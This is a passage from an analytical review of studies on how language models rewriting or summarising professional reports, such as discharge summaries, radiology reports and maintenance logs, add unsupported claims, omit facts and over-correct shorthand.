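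Williams and colleagues also sorted GPT-4's hallucinations by content, and their counts add up to 48. The largest group, 15 cases, came from redaction. Software had removed identifying details from the notes, and evidently some clinical words too. GPT-4 filled the gaps with plausible content, such as "headache". In 11 cases, it invented follow-up with outpatient specialists, including rheumatology and neurology appointments. In seven, it made up return precautions, which tell patients which symptoms mean they should return to hospital.

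Of the 33 hallucinations that did not come from redaction, 27 concerned what should happen after the patient left. Besides the specialist appointments and return precautions, they included plans for medication, visits to the family doctor and other instructions. The model probably added these because a discharge summary usually ends with a plan and precautions, and the note did not provide them. The other six hallucinations concerned the visit itself, such as a nitroglycerin spray that the patient never received.

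Ordinary reports contain blank fields, illegible words and references to missing attachments rather than redacted passages. A model might well fill these gaps as it fills redactions, although this study did not test that. Redaction also makes the other counts less certain, because a few of the "invented" precautions could have been in the deleted text.

An emergency physician scored each GPT-4 error for potential harm, from 0 for none to 7 for death. Hallucinations averaged 0.42, less than omissions or inaccuracies. But the highest score in the study, a 6, was for a hallucination. GPT-4 had filled in a redacted diagnosis as vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", for a patient who had a migraine. Most unrequested follow-up advice leads at worst to an unnecessary appointment, so the low average is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong guess at a diagnosis can cause.

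Much newer models still add unsupported claims when they draft. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared consent texts for 70 rheumatology patients at a Beijing hospital. These texts explain a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives before the patient agrees to it. DeepSeek-V4-pro, which the researchers tested in June 2026, drafted its versions from each patient's case data rather than rewriting the physician's text, which it never saw.

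Two physicians traced every clinical statement back to the case data, and a third settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 19 of the 70 model texts (27.1 percent) and in none of the 70 physician texts. Most of the hallucinations were medically reasonable inferences that the model had stated as facts about the patient.

In a second part of the study, three other rheumatologists scored the same texts with the full case data in front of them, but without knowing who or what had written each text. They preferred the model's texts overall, with a median score of 60 against 50. Both sets had a median of 4 for fidelity to the source, and the small difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Scoring whole texts for quality evidently exposed the unsupported claims less clearly than checking each statement did.

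Physicians also sometimes add details that are not in the record. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (Hudon, 2026) summarises a study by Williams and colleagues in which physicians' discharge narratives averaged 0.31 hallucinations and GPT-4 Turbo's averaged 0.23. But physicians have met the patient and may write down something true that is not in the chart, which reviewers who have only the chart would count as unsupported.

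### Newer models and unrequested advice

Other recent tests have found much lower rates. Hudon lists a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro produced hallucinations in 2 of 100 clinical summaries. *CHASE* (2026), a study of how web pages change when their owners compete for ranking, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare pages rewritten by a GPT model with their previous versions, and found fabricated facts in 3.4 percent of the rewrites.

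Unsupported claims remain a problem, even though these figures are lower than the 42 percent for GPT-4. In the consent texts, a 2026 model still produced them in more than a quarter of documents. The lower figures come from web pages rather than professional reports, a model did the checking, and the researchers had already rejected rewrites that were less than half or more than one and a half times as long as their source. An audit for fabricated facts might also miss speculation about consequences, such as the remark about the doctor's vacation. All of these tests predate the models released in autumn 2026, which may do better.

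*Grounded Optimization* (2026), which describes a system for rewriting personal documents, reports that telling a model not to add anything greatly reduces violations but is not enough on weaker models or at higher temperatures. The system therefore also counts the entries and bullet points before and after a rewrite. This check can catch lost content, but not a new claim inside an existing bullet point.

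Few studies count unrequested recommendations separately, but Bozer and Pekçevik (2025) scored them in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Explaining Radiology Reports*. In May 2025, they gave 100 reports to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot and asked, "Can you explain my radiology report?" Two radiologists scored each answer from 0 to 2 for clinical suggestions, meaning attempts to recommend a diagnosis or treatment. One of their examples mentions a possible cause for a finding and adds that doctors commonly manage it by controlling blood pressure.

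Each answer could score at most 2 for clinical suggestions, and the averages were 1.09 for ChatGPT, 1.50 for Gemini and 1.69 for Copilot. At least 55 of ChatGPT's 100 answers, 75 of Gemini's and 85 of Copilot's therefore contained some suggestion. These numbers don't apply directly to rewriting, because a request for an explanation invites more comment than a request for a rewrite, and all three systems have newer versions.

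The radiologists also gave every system an average of 1.97 out of 2 for medical correctness. They gave full marks to any answer that accurately reflected the key findings, even if it added something the radiologist had not mentioned, such as a treatment recommendation.

AI tools also add unrequested advice to the notes they draft. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers tests of 20 AI scribes on simulated visits. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), nine of the 20 fabricated information and made suggestions about treatment, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test that nobody had mentioned. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025. The count of nine includes any product that made such an error at least once and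 doesn't measure how often each product made it.

A well-chosen prompt can keep additions low. *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool* describes a system for simplifying radiology findings. Its developers compared 79 prompts and chose one that asked the model to interpret a finding at the reading level of a ten-year-old. Two radiologists judged the output accurate 85 percent of the time, with "little to no extraneous content". Models can evidently simplify a finding without adding much, at least when they work on one finding at a time.

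### Whether a true addition is still unfaithful

Some of what a model adds to a report is true. Seals do need regular maintenance, and the family doctor's vacation may well have affected the patient's care. If all the additions are correct, readers may reasonably ask what is wrong with them.

A rewrite can misrepresent its source even when everything it adds is true. When an author vouches for a statement in a professional report, the author is prepared to stand behind it and can explain how they learned it. Readers take a rewrite under the author's name as the author's own statement, so an added fact attributes to the author something they did not vouch for.

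Suppose the rewritten pump note correctly added that the bearing was hot when the pump restarted. A fitter could safely rely on that detail, but an investigator would wrongly conclude that the operator knew about the hot bearing at 14:25 and restarted the pump anyway.

Forensic psychiatry reports serve as evidence in court. Hudon cites professional guidance that psychiatrists should separate verified from unverified information, and facts from inferences and impressions, in these reports. Anything the model adds blurs these distinctions even if it is accurate, because the psychiatrist can't explain under cross-examination how they came to know it. A pump operator's note rarely ends up in court, but after an accident the operator would also be asked how they knew what it says.

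The premise about readers is also realistic, since professionals usually remain responsible for records that a model helped to write. UK social workers bear this responsibility in full. They told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, that they had caught false reports of suicidal ideation in AI-written records (Parker, 2026, *Scribe and prejudice?*). Readers who know that a model rewrote a report might attribute less of it to the author, but without the source they would have to discount all of it, including the author's own observations.

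For the same reason, a sentence can be acceptable from one writer and not from another. A physician who adds a remembered detail to a discharge summary can vouch for it, but a model that guesses the same detail correctly cannot, and the physician whose name is on the summary may never have noticed the addition.

Explanations help readers, which is a good reason for a rewrite to define technical terms that the source leaves undefined. Patients can now open their own radiology reports, and *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* notes that radiologists seldom have time to write a second version for them. A rewrite that kept "granuloma" without explaining it would be faithful but of little use to most patients. An author who uses a technical term already accepts its ordinary meaning, and anyone can check a definition without asking the author.

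However, explanations often go further than defining a term. The rewritten chest report that explained "granuloma" also told the patient that granulomas are usually harmless. That is true, but a patient will read it as the radiologist's opinion of the one in their own lung. The radiologist may share that opinion, or may have deliberately withheld it until a later scan. An explanation can also misstate what the author meant, as when "n3" was explained as "three times a day". So the objection only justifies telling lay readers what a word means, not how worried to be.

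Another objection is that a report already implies some of what a rewrite adds. The pump note gives the times of the trip and the restart, so a sentence saying the pump was off for 15 minutes is not an addition, because the operator could not dispute it. The difficulty is deciding which statements a report implies.

One workable test is whether the author could deny the new claim without contradicting the report. The 15 minutes is not an addition by this test, because the operator could not deny it. But the psychiatrist could have written that the family doctor was going on vacation and a colleague would cover, so the patient's care would not suffer. The claim about the patient's care is therefore an addition, even if most readers would have guessed it.

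The test is strict, and professional readers do rely on such guesses. One psychiatric note recorded that an urge to punish had disappeared, followed by a dash and "no more taking Paracetamol". Paracetamol can damage the liver, and a psychiatrist would understand that the patient had been taking it to self-harm and had stopped. The rewrite put the two facts into separate sentences. Each was literally correct, but Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues still counted an error because the rewrite lost the connection the psychiatrist meant. In another note, they faulted the model for spelling out something the psychiatrist only might have meant. Such judgements may partly explain the reviewers' low agreement. In the paracetamol note, the model could have avoided both kinds of error by keeping the two facts in one sentence, which would have preserved the hint without turning it into a claim.

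A defender of additions can also reply that a model could mark them. If a rewrite put its explanations and advice in brackets, or in a separate section labeled as the model's comments, readers would not attribute them to the author, and the argument about vouching would no longer apply. This is a good answer for explanations and general advice, and it fits OpenAI's guidance that a model may point out a problem in a user's text without fixing it.

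Labeling a model's additions works less well for the ones that are hardest to see. To label a claim as its own, a model has to distinguish it from the claims in the source, and the summaries that filled in redacted diagnoses presented them like any other fact. A label also corrects only the attribution, so a patient might still try to attend a made-up follow-up appointment that appears in brackets. Labels can also get lost if a colleague copies a paragraph into another document without its heading.

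An addition is acceptable if the report's author reads it, agrees with it and keeps it, because the author then vouches for it like the rest of the report. But the author has to notice it first, and detail typical of the genre is easy to overlook in a fluent draft. Xie and colleagues recommend a simpler rule for missing data, which is to keep a phrase such as "information not provided" in the text so that the physician can see the gap and fill it in.

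## Facts and figures that are left out

A reader can question an added sentence because it is there on the page. An omission leaves nothing to question. Suppose a model had returned this version of the pump note:

> Pump P-2 tripped during the shift, probably because of the seal. It restarted a little later and ran well. The bearing may need checking next shift.

This version contains no false statement, but it leaves out both times, the pressure, the check for leaks and operator J. Articles, verbs and connecting words replace them, so the version has 26 words, the same as the operator's note, and the length ratio is 1.0. A supervisor would have no particular reason to go back to the original.

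A reader can check for additions by searching the source for support for each sentence of the rewrite. Checking for omissions requires starting from the source and often deciding which of its claims matter. In *OmitEHR*, a study of AI-written hospital summaries, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) say omissions are harder to detect because there is "no fixed set of claims to verify". The patient notes in their study ran to about 580 sentences per hospital stay. A rewritten report is easier to check in principle, because it should keep all the source's claims unless the user asked for cuts.

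Language models also find additions more easily than omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models poems, number sequences and proposed changes to code, each with a copy that had parts deleted, and asked what was missing. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the models scored between 86.2 and 99.5 percent at spotting insertions, but 56.9 percent lower on average at spotting deletions. One proposed cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to each other, because a deleted passage leaves no tokens to relate to. The models did better when a placeholder marked each deletion. Newer models may do better, but these omissions were also easy enough for a simple program to find, which may not be true when a rewrite has reworded every sentence.

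### Deliberate selection and silent loss

Someone who asks for a 100-word summary expects it to leave facts out, so the summary should be judged by which facts the writer chose to keep. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and family doctors to summarize each of 70 invented patient records in about 100 words. Doctors who rated the summaries without knowing who had written them thought GPT-4 was less likely to omit important information.

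GPT-4 also kept more superfluous information than the doctors did. Raters agreed that its summaries were free of such information in 40.5 percent of ratings, compared with 91.9 percent for the doctors' summaries. Overall, the raters slightly preferred the doctors' summaries, scoring them 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's 7.00.

A loss is silent when nothing in the request would lead the user to expect it. For example, leaving the restart time out of the pump note is a silent loss if the user asked only for a clearer version. It counts as selection if the user asked for a one-line summary, which has to omit some details.

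Leaving out a fact or figure can be harmless. A useful test is whether the missing claim would change a reader's decision. A pressure reading, for example, probably makes no difference to someone planning the next shift, but an investigator may need it to work out why a pump tripped. The person who requests a rewrite often can't know who will read it later, which is a reason to keep claims that seem unimportant now.

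### Spine reports that kept their length

Khazanchi and colleagues' study of 93 lower-back MRI reports shows that rewrites can leave out important information even when they are about as long as their sources. The plain-language rewrites, by a June 2023 version of GPT-4, averaged 400 words, compared with 412 for the originals. A spine surgeon compared every rewrite with its source. An omission counted as major if it concerned compressed nerves, signs of instability, the severity or location of stenosis (narrowing of the spaces that nerves pass through), earlier surgery or implants, or anything else that could affect a treatment decision.

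| Error | Rewrites affected, of 93 |
|---|---|
| Major omission | 33 (35%) |
| Minor omission | 19 (20%) |
| Major inaccuracy | 6 (6%) |
| Minor inaccuracy | 3 (3%) |

The surgeon found no errors at all in 36 of the rewrites. In the others, omissions were far more common than false statements.

One of the major omissions came from merging findings. The radiologist described six levels of the spine one by one, with moderate narrowing of the central canal at one level, milder narrowing at two others, and no significant narrowing at a fourth, L2-L3. The rewrite listed five levels together and described them all as having "various degrees of narrowing", so a patient can't tell which level is worst.

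The merged sentence also wrongly puts bulging discs at all five levels, although the radiologist described none at L2-L3. The study uses this passage as an example of an omission, but the passage also shows that grouping findings can attach them to the wrong place.

Even a minor omission can change how a report reads. A radiologist noted a 2.2 mm lesion that "may represent an atypical hemangioma or other nonaggressive bony lesion". The rewrite mentioned a small area "that's not clearly identified" and recommended a follow-up scan. A patient reading it would not learn that the likely explanations were harmless.

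Khazanchi and colleagues then added five examples to the prompt, drawn at random from the 36 faultless rewrites, and reran the 57 reports whose rewrites had faults. Major omissions fell from 33 reports (58 percent) to four (7 percent), and minor omissions from 19 to two. Major inaccuracies fell from six to two, which could be chance. The new rewrites were longer and about half a school grade harder to read. The remaining omissions concerned earlier operations, existing implants and the location of narrowing.

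This is a large improvement from an easy change, but the study design probably makes it look larger than it is. One surgeon judged both rounds, so some of the improvement could come from inconsistent scoring. The researchers also did not run the new prompt on the 36 reports that had gone well the first time, where it might have introduced errors. And because the examples came from the same hospital's reports, the gain may be smaller at other hospitals.

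The published averages also imply that the 36 faultless rewrites averaged about 430 words, compared with 381 for the faulty ones. Longer rewrites may therefore have kept more of the source, although the study does not give the source lengths for the two groups.

### Situation reports with the right headings

A full set of headings, like a steady length, can make a report look complete when facts are missing. After a disaster, relief organisations publish situation reports on needs, casualties and the response. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 of these professional reports with 261 drafts by two DeepSeek-V4 models, covering five disasters. The models wrote their drafts from English-language tweets posted on the day and did not rewrite existing reports.

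Kumar derived 15 expected topics from the professional reports and used other models to score how fully each report covered them. For Cyclone Idai in 2019, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the best group of drafts scored 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the professional reports scored higher with three other judge models.

The figures matched much less well. Kumar used a program to search the drafts for numbers from same-day official reports, and it found 11.0 percent of them for Idai, 5.4 percent for Hurricane Irma and 8.9 percent for Hurricane Maria. For deaths, injuries and missing people, the shares were higher but uneven, at 33.0, 52.1 and 12.5 percent. In all five disasters, the drafts stated their own date, issuing organisation and update number less often than the professional reports did.

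The details most likely to be missing from a complete-looking draft were exact figures and information about where the report came from. This does not show that the models discarded them, because most of the official figures never appeared in the tweets. Kumar checked 50 figures that the program had marked as absent from the tweets and found that 45 were absent. Tweets are also unlikely to contain a report's update number.

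Something similar could happen with an ordinary rewrite. The author's name, the date and the report number are often in a form around the text, so the model can't keep them if the user pastes only the text.

### Omission counts for clinical summaries

In studies of AI-written clinical summaries, omissions usually outnumber hallucinations. Hudon lists two recent examples, one with 25 omissions and 2 hallucinations in 100 summaries, and another with 6 omissions and 1 hallucination in 50 notes. The original studies show that these counts need careful reading.

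The 50 notes come from *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025). At a hospital in Seoul, a small model built on Llama 3 drafted discharge notes from other parts of the patients' records. The one hallucination described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. For the six omissions, the researchers checked 36 notes that six physicians had written by hand about the same patients, and 21 left out the same item.

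Song and colleagues conclude that the missing items were probably unimportant. That may be right, but the physicians took a median of 69.5 seconds to write a note by hand, so they may have left things out because they were in a hurry.

When the physicians edited the drafts, five of the six deleted the invented splint and dressing. The study does not report whether anyone restored the missing items. Editing lowered the drafts' average completeness score from 4.34 to 4.23 out of 5 and raised their average conciseness score from 3.98 to 4.23, so the physicians seem to have cut more than they added.

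The 100 summaries come from a pilot by Grolleau and colleagues at Stanford, in which 11 hospital physicians received discharge summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro every morning. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the physicians found omissions in 25 percent of summaries, inaccuracies in 20 percent and hallucinations in 2 percent.

Most of the omissions seemed harmless. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 percent of summaries. It quotes the researchers describing three kinds of omission. Some were plans for stable chronic conditions. Others were signs of diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses, which could matter a great deal to the next physician. A third group were details that the summary mentioned with too little emphasis.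 These are not strictly omissions, so the 25 percent figure is partly an overcount.

The only summary rated as likely to cause moderate harm described a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had finished a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral antibiotics were preventive, given for an unrelated condition. The switch did happen, but without those facts a reader would assume the first infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided the summary posed no risk.

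The 25 percent figure may also be an undercount, because it includes only what busy physicians noticed. Lin and colleagues made omissions easier to notice by training a model on 3,500 past hospital stays to predict which sentences from the notes physicians would include in a summary. For each of 25 new summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system listed ten sentences that looked important but that the summary did not cover. Two clinicians independently judged whether each was a meaningful omission, and they agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

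The same model therefore appears to leave something out in a quarter of summaries or in nearly all of them, depending on how people check. Other differences between the studies must explain part of the gap. The Stanford pilot used a more elaborate process with several rounds of drafting, and its physicians knew the patients. The clinicians in the other study saw no decoys, so it is unclear how readily they would have accepted any suggestion. They also disagreed on 70 of the 141 sentences that at least one of them called a meaningful omission.

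Older tools left out information too. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten physicians' comments on 147 summaries by the original GPT-4 from March 2023. That model could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, so it never received some notes. But one physician commented that the summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was in a note the model had summarised.

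| Summaries and model | Omissions | Hallucinations | What the numbers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 emergency summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo (Hudon) | 50 | 64 | Summaries with at least one |
| 100 emergency summaries, GPT-4 (Hudon) | 47 | 42 | Summaries with at least one |
| 147 chart summaries, GPT-4 (Kahl and colleagues) | 46 | 5 | Physicians' comments |
| 50 emergency discharge notes, Llama 3 variant (Song and colleagues) | 6 | 1 | Cases found in an audit |
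| 100 hospital summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Stanford University) | 25 | 2 | Summaries flagged by physicians |

The GPT-3.5 row shows that omissions are not always the most common error. Khazanchi and colleagues cite another exception, an early ChatGPT study by Jeblick and colleagues, in which 51 percent of simplified radiology reports contained incorrect text and 22 percent omitted relevant information. In the psychiatric notes, which grew by 39 percent, reviewers found a lot of speculation and no omissions.

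A summary has to be shorter than the records it covers, so it must leave some facts out. For rewrites, the balance between additions and omissions probably depends on the length of the source, because expanding a short note encourages additions and condensing a long report requires cuts.

### Omissions by human writers

People also leave things out. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed two discharge summaries for each of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco, one written by a physician and one by GPT-4 Turbo, without knowing which was which. The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' averaged 1.82. Most of the difference came from omissions. Hudon reports an average of 1.75 omissions per summary for the model and 0.86 for the physicians.

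The model left out more than the physicians did, but the average potential for harm per error was almost identical, at 1.35 and 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 7. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' could have caused permanent harm. All but one of these, a model error, were omissions.

The length of a summary also seems to affect how much it leaves out. At the Dutch hospital where GPT-4o wrote much shorter summaries than the physicians, Mehri and colleagues found that reviewers gave the model's summaries a lower median score for completeness (4.5 against 5 out of 5) and the same median score for correctness. In New York, where the model's summaries were longer than the physicians', Small and colleagues found that they were at least as complete but contained more invented statements. Two hospitals are too few to establish a rule, but the results are consistent with a trade-off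 between omitting information and inventing it.

The comparison with physicians is a fair defence of using models to draft reports, because when no report exists yet, the alternative is often for a tired person to write one later that is also incomplete.

When a model drops facts from a report it rewrites, its omissions add to those the author made in deciding what to record. If an author records 90 percent of what matters and the rewrite keeps 90 percent of that, the reader gets 81 percent. The author's omissions do not excuse the model's, because the facts the model dropped were in the source and it only had to keep them.

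A single widely used tool may also omit details more uniformly than many human authors would. The tool that Kahl and colleagues studied used one fixed prompt everywhere, and they suspect that this caused some of the omissions, because emergency physicians and family doctors need different details. A physician who tends to leave out kidney problems affects only their own patients, but a hospital-wide prompt with the same effect removes them from everyone's reports, so a colleague who compares several reports will find nothing unusual.

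## Removing errors, shorthand and personal voice

Users who ask a model to tidy a note expect it to remove typing errors, and they wouldn't count changing "Ck" to "check" as an omission. But the model may also "correct" things that aren't errors, because professional reports contain many spellings, abbreviations and phrases that look wrong only to outsiders.

### When an error is noise

As in the pump note, the same feature of a source can be noise for one use and evidence for another. Scholars of medieval manuscripts have the same problem. A palaeographic transcription stays close to what the scribe wrote, while a normalised edition uses standard forms that most readers and programs can handle. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) reports that models trained to turn page images directly into normalised text tend to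 over-normalise and hallucinate.

What to do with an apparent error depends on whether removing it would change any decision the reader has to make, and whether the editor can tell what the author meant. One can be true without the other, as four invented cases show.

Suppose a nurse writes that a patient takes "hydralyzine", which is not the name of any drug. Changing one letter gives hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and changing two gives hydroxyzine, an antihistamine used for itching. A spelling checker would pick hydralazine, the closer match, but if the note is about a rash, the nurse probably meant hydroxyzine. The misspelling is no use to anyone treating the patient, but silently correcting it could put the wrong drug on the chart. For a pharmacist investigating why the patient received the wrong tablets, the misspelling is evidence because it may have caused the error.

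A wrong time is harder to repair. If the pump note said the pump tripped at 14:10 and restarted at 13:25, at least one of the times would be wrong. The obvious repair is to change the restart time to 14:25, but the operator might have meant 15:25. Someone planning the next shift can ignore the problem, but an investigator can't, and might learn from the error itself, for example that the operator wrote the note from memory.

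The abbreviation "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or for mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. The rest of the note usually makes clear which one the author meant. If it doesn't, keeping "MS" preserves what the author wrote, while expanding it could introduce an error. A wrong guess can turn a package size into a dosing instruction, as happened when the psychiatric rewrite changed "n3" to "three times a day".

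A building inspector writes that the render on a north wall is "drummy". In the building trade, this means that it sounds hollow when tapped, which suggests that it has come away from the wall. A model might take the word for a misspelling of "crummy" and write "in poor condition", which would delete the finding. A homeowner who doesn't know the word needs an explanation next to it.

### Silent and flagged corrections

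A *silent correction* changes the text without marking the change. A *flagged correction* shows the reader where the doubt is, as in "hydralyzine [hydralazine or hydroxyzine?]". Professional editors use flags routinely. *Can ChatGPT Do the Same?* (Janssen, Raven and colleagues, 2026) describes how editors hand a problem they cannot solve themselves back to the author, or ask for the author's input and solve it together.

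A sensible rule is to correct silently when every competent reader would make the same change, and to flag everything else. "Nxt" can become "next" without comment, but the drug name and the impossible restart time need a flag, and "drummy" needs to stay. If every change were flagged, a report typed entirely in capitals would have a flag on nearly every word, and readers would soon skip them all, including the one about the drug.

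Silent corrections do less harm if the source stays attached to the rewrite, because a reader with doubts can check the source. Readers lose this safeguard when someone pastes the rewrite over the source.

### Cleaning rocket maintenance reports

In *Automatic normalization of noisy technical reports with an LLM*, Maarouf and Tanguy (2025) tested whether a model can clean reports without changing their vocabulary. They used 1,050 French anomaly reports that operators wrote while maintaining the Ariane 5 rocket. The reports averaged 19 words, which makes them similar to the pump note. Most of the text was in capitals without accents, with missing spaces, some misspellings, and many acronyms and component numbers.

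The reports were confidential, so the researchers used three small models from 2024 that run on a local workstation: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The shortest prompt described the setting and told the model to standardise the text without "modifying, reformulating, or changing any words". Longer prompts added the purpose of the cleaning, then a list of errors to correct, then two worked examples. The prompts with the list also told the model to keep unfamiliar words and return no notes, so it could not flag its corrections.

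To score the results, Maarouf and Tanguy corrected 15 reports by hand and calculated the *character error rate* (CER) against these reference versions:

CER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / characters in the reference

The numerator is the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn the text into the reference. For the last line of the pump note, the reference might be "Check bearing next shift?", which has 25 characters including spaces.

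| Version | Edits needed | CER |
|---|---|---|
| Ck bearing nxt shift? | 4 | 0.16 |
| Check bearing last shift? | 3 | 0.12 |
| Check bearing next shift. | 1 | 0.04 |
| Check bearing next shift? | 0 | 0 |

The operator's shorthand has the worst score, although it means the same as the reference. The version with the wrong shift scores better, and the version that turns a question into an instruction scores better still. CER counts every character equally, so it can measure how closely a text matches the reference's characters but not whether it kept the meaning.

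Maarouf and Tanguy therefore added a second test. Linguists had marked 1,406 phrases in the original reports that indicate a type of problem, such as a leak or a missing part, and sorted them into 12 classes. The researchers trained two classifiers, programs that learn to find and label these phrases, on the original reports and again on each of the five best cleaned versions. They scored the classifiers with the F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses phrases or labels them wrongly.

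| Reports | CER, three models | F-score, two classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Cleaned, shortest prompt | 0.28–0.35 | Not tested |
| Cleaned, purpose added | 0.34–0.39 | Not tested |
| Cleaned, list of errors added | 0.06–0.10 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Cleaned, two examples added | 0.07–0.08 | 0.62–0.70 |

The list of errors made the biggest difference to CER. Without it, the models sometimes rewrote freely. For example, when a terse report said that something was off when it should have been on, Llama 3 rewrote this as the French for "on the occasion of the stop expected on board". With the list, Llama 3 reproduced the report almost perfectly.

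Even so, both classifiers scored lower on every cleaned version of the reports than on the originals, where each scored 0.74. In one case, the model had replaced "défectueux" (defective) with "défaut" (defect). In these reports, "defective" means that a component doesn't work, while "defect" usually means that it is out of specification, so the classifier put the problem in the wrong class. The swap takes only six character edits, which would add 0.05 to the CER of a 120-character report.

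The size of the loss is uncertain. The test set had only 292 phrases, so the smallest drop, from 0.74 to 0.71, could be due to chance. The researchers also picked the two classifiers that did best on the original reports, and they used an alignment program to carry the linguists' labels over to the cleaned text, which may have misplaced some. Before training, they converted the original reports to lower case, a simple rule that removes the most visible noise and cannot swap one word for another. The study therefore compared lowercasing with cleaning by a model, and the classifiers did better with lowercasing.

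Even people find it hard to keep the vocabulary fixed. One of the two worked examples in the longest prompt changes "sur" (on) to "du" (of), presumably by accident. The same example mentions components OVM50005 and OVM5006. One of these numbers may contain a typing error, since they differ in length, but the correction rightly leaves both alone because nothing in the text shows which to change or how.

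### The case for cleaning

Leaving shorthand in place can also cause errors. When Maarouf and Tanguy ran a standard part-of-speech tagger on the Ariane reports, it had an error rate of 20 percent. *Preprocessing of Physician Notes by LLMs Improves Clinical Concept Extraction* describes a more successful cleaning of 1,618 neurology notes. After a model corrected spelling and grammar and expanded acronyms, software extracted clinical concepts better. The study reports that no information was lost. The results may differ because concept extraction tools look for standard medical terms, while the Ariane classifiers were trained on the operators' shorthand.

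Singh and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of both the benefits and the drawbacks of cleaning. They took 1,000 questions from a US medical exam, each describing a patient, and had a Gemini model retell every case in three voices. One was a clinician's, another was a patient's who talked about money and work, and the third was a patient's who talked about family and tradition, often in metaphors. A second check confirmed that all three versions contained every fact from the original case.

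Open models, which anyone can download and run, then chose a diagnosis or treatment from four options. Across the 11 models that could complete all the steps, accuracy was 64.5 percent on the clinical version and 54.7 percent on the patients' accounts. In one case, a patient with a form of dementia said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of the 11 models wrongly chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for visual hallucinations. On the clinical version, which recorded that he denied hallucinations, eight chose the right answer.

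The researchers then had each model restate the patient's account as a clinical vignette and answer from the vignette. The gap in accuracy between the patients' accounts and the clinical version fell to 4.7 points. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points on the patients' accounts and dropped by 1.2 on the clinical version, so about three-quarters of the narrowing came from better answers to the patients' accounts. Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking closed only 14 percent of the gap.

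Part of the benefit came from giving the models the exam's own question sentence after they restated an account, since many of the patients' accounts had paraphrased it. In the 207 cases where both accounts already contained the sentence, restating them still narrowed the gap by 3.3 points.

However, the vignettes omitted some facts. *Fact recall*, the share of the source's facts that a rewrite keeps, was 0.96 when the models restated the clinical version, 0.84 for the accounts about money and work, and 0.81 for those about family and tradition. A Gemini model made these counts on a sample, and no clinician checked them.

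The models also often invented details. Of the vignettes based on patients' accounts, 34 percent gave an age in numerals that did not appear in the account, and half of these ages were off by eight years or more. The prompt listed age first among the facts to keep, and exam vignettes nearly always begin with it. Only about half of the accounts gave the age in numerals, so the models probably added one in most of the other cases.

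The models added vital signs, laboratory values or doses with no basis in the account to 29 percent of the vignettes about money and work and 19 percent of those about family and tradition. The rate ranged from 5 percent for Gemma 3 12B to 39 percent for Ministral 8B. Each medically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point.

A model invented all of the patients in this study. The man with dementia compares the words he can't find to "shy birds in a thicket", and few real patients talk like that. Singh and colleagues describe the voices as controlled templates, not portraits of real communities. The clinical versions were also generated at a lower temperature than the others, so the voice may not explain the whole gap. The study still supports the conclusion that cleaning the text can help with one specific use, answering a diagnostic question,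 while making it a worse record of what the patient said.

The same accounts show that whether a detail matters depends on how the rewrite will be used. The prompt told the models to drop money worries, family pressure and emotion. In another version of the dementia case, the man says he stayed away from doctors because each visit costs him a week's profit from his shop. That sentence is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but it may be the most useful one in the account for the person who arranges his next appointment. Singh and colleagues warn that such rewrites must not replace the patient's own words in a clinical record.

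### When "minimal" edits are not minimal

When models clean up a text, they can also change things that aren't errors. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' edits of the 86 student essays with the students' own revisions, made after an expert's feedback in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students typically changed the frequency of any word class, such as nouns or pronouns, by less than 5 percent. Given the same feedback and asked for "minimal" edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent.

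According to the appendix, the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which does not call for a minimal edit. A model that replaces most of the wording but keeps the length has therefore followed the instructions. These numbers are good evidence of what a model does when asked for a rewrite, but they are poor evidence of how it would handle a request to change as little as possible.

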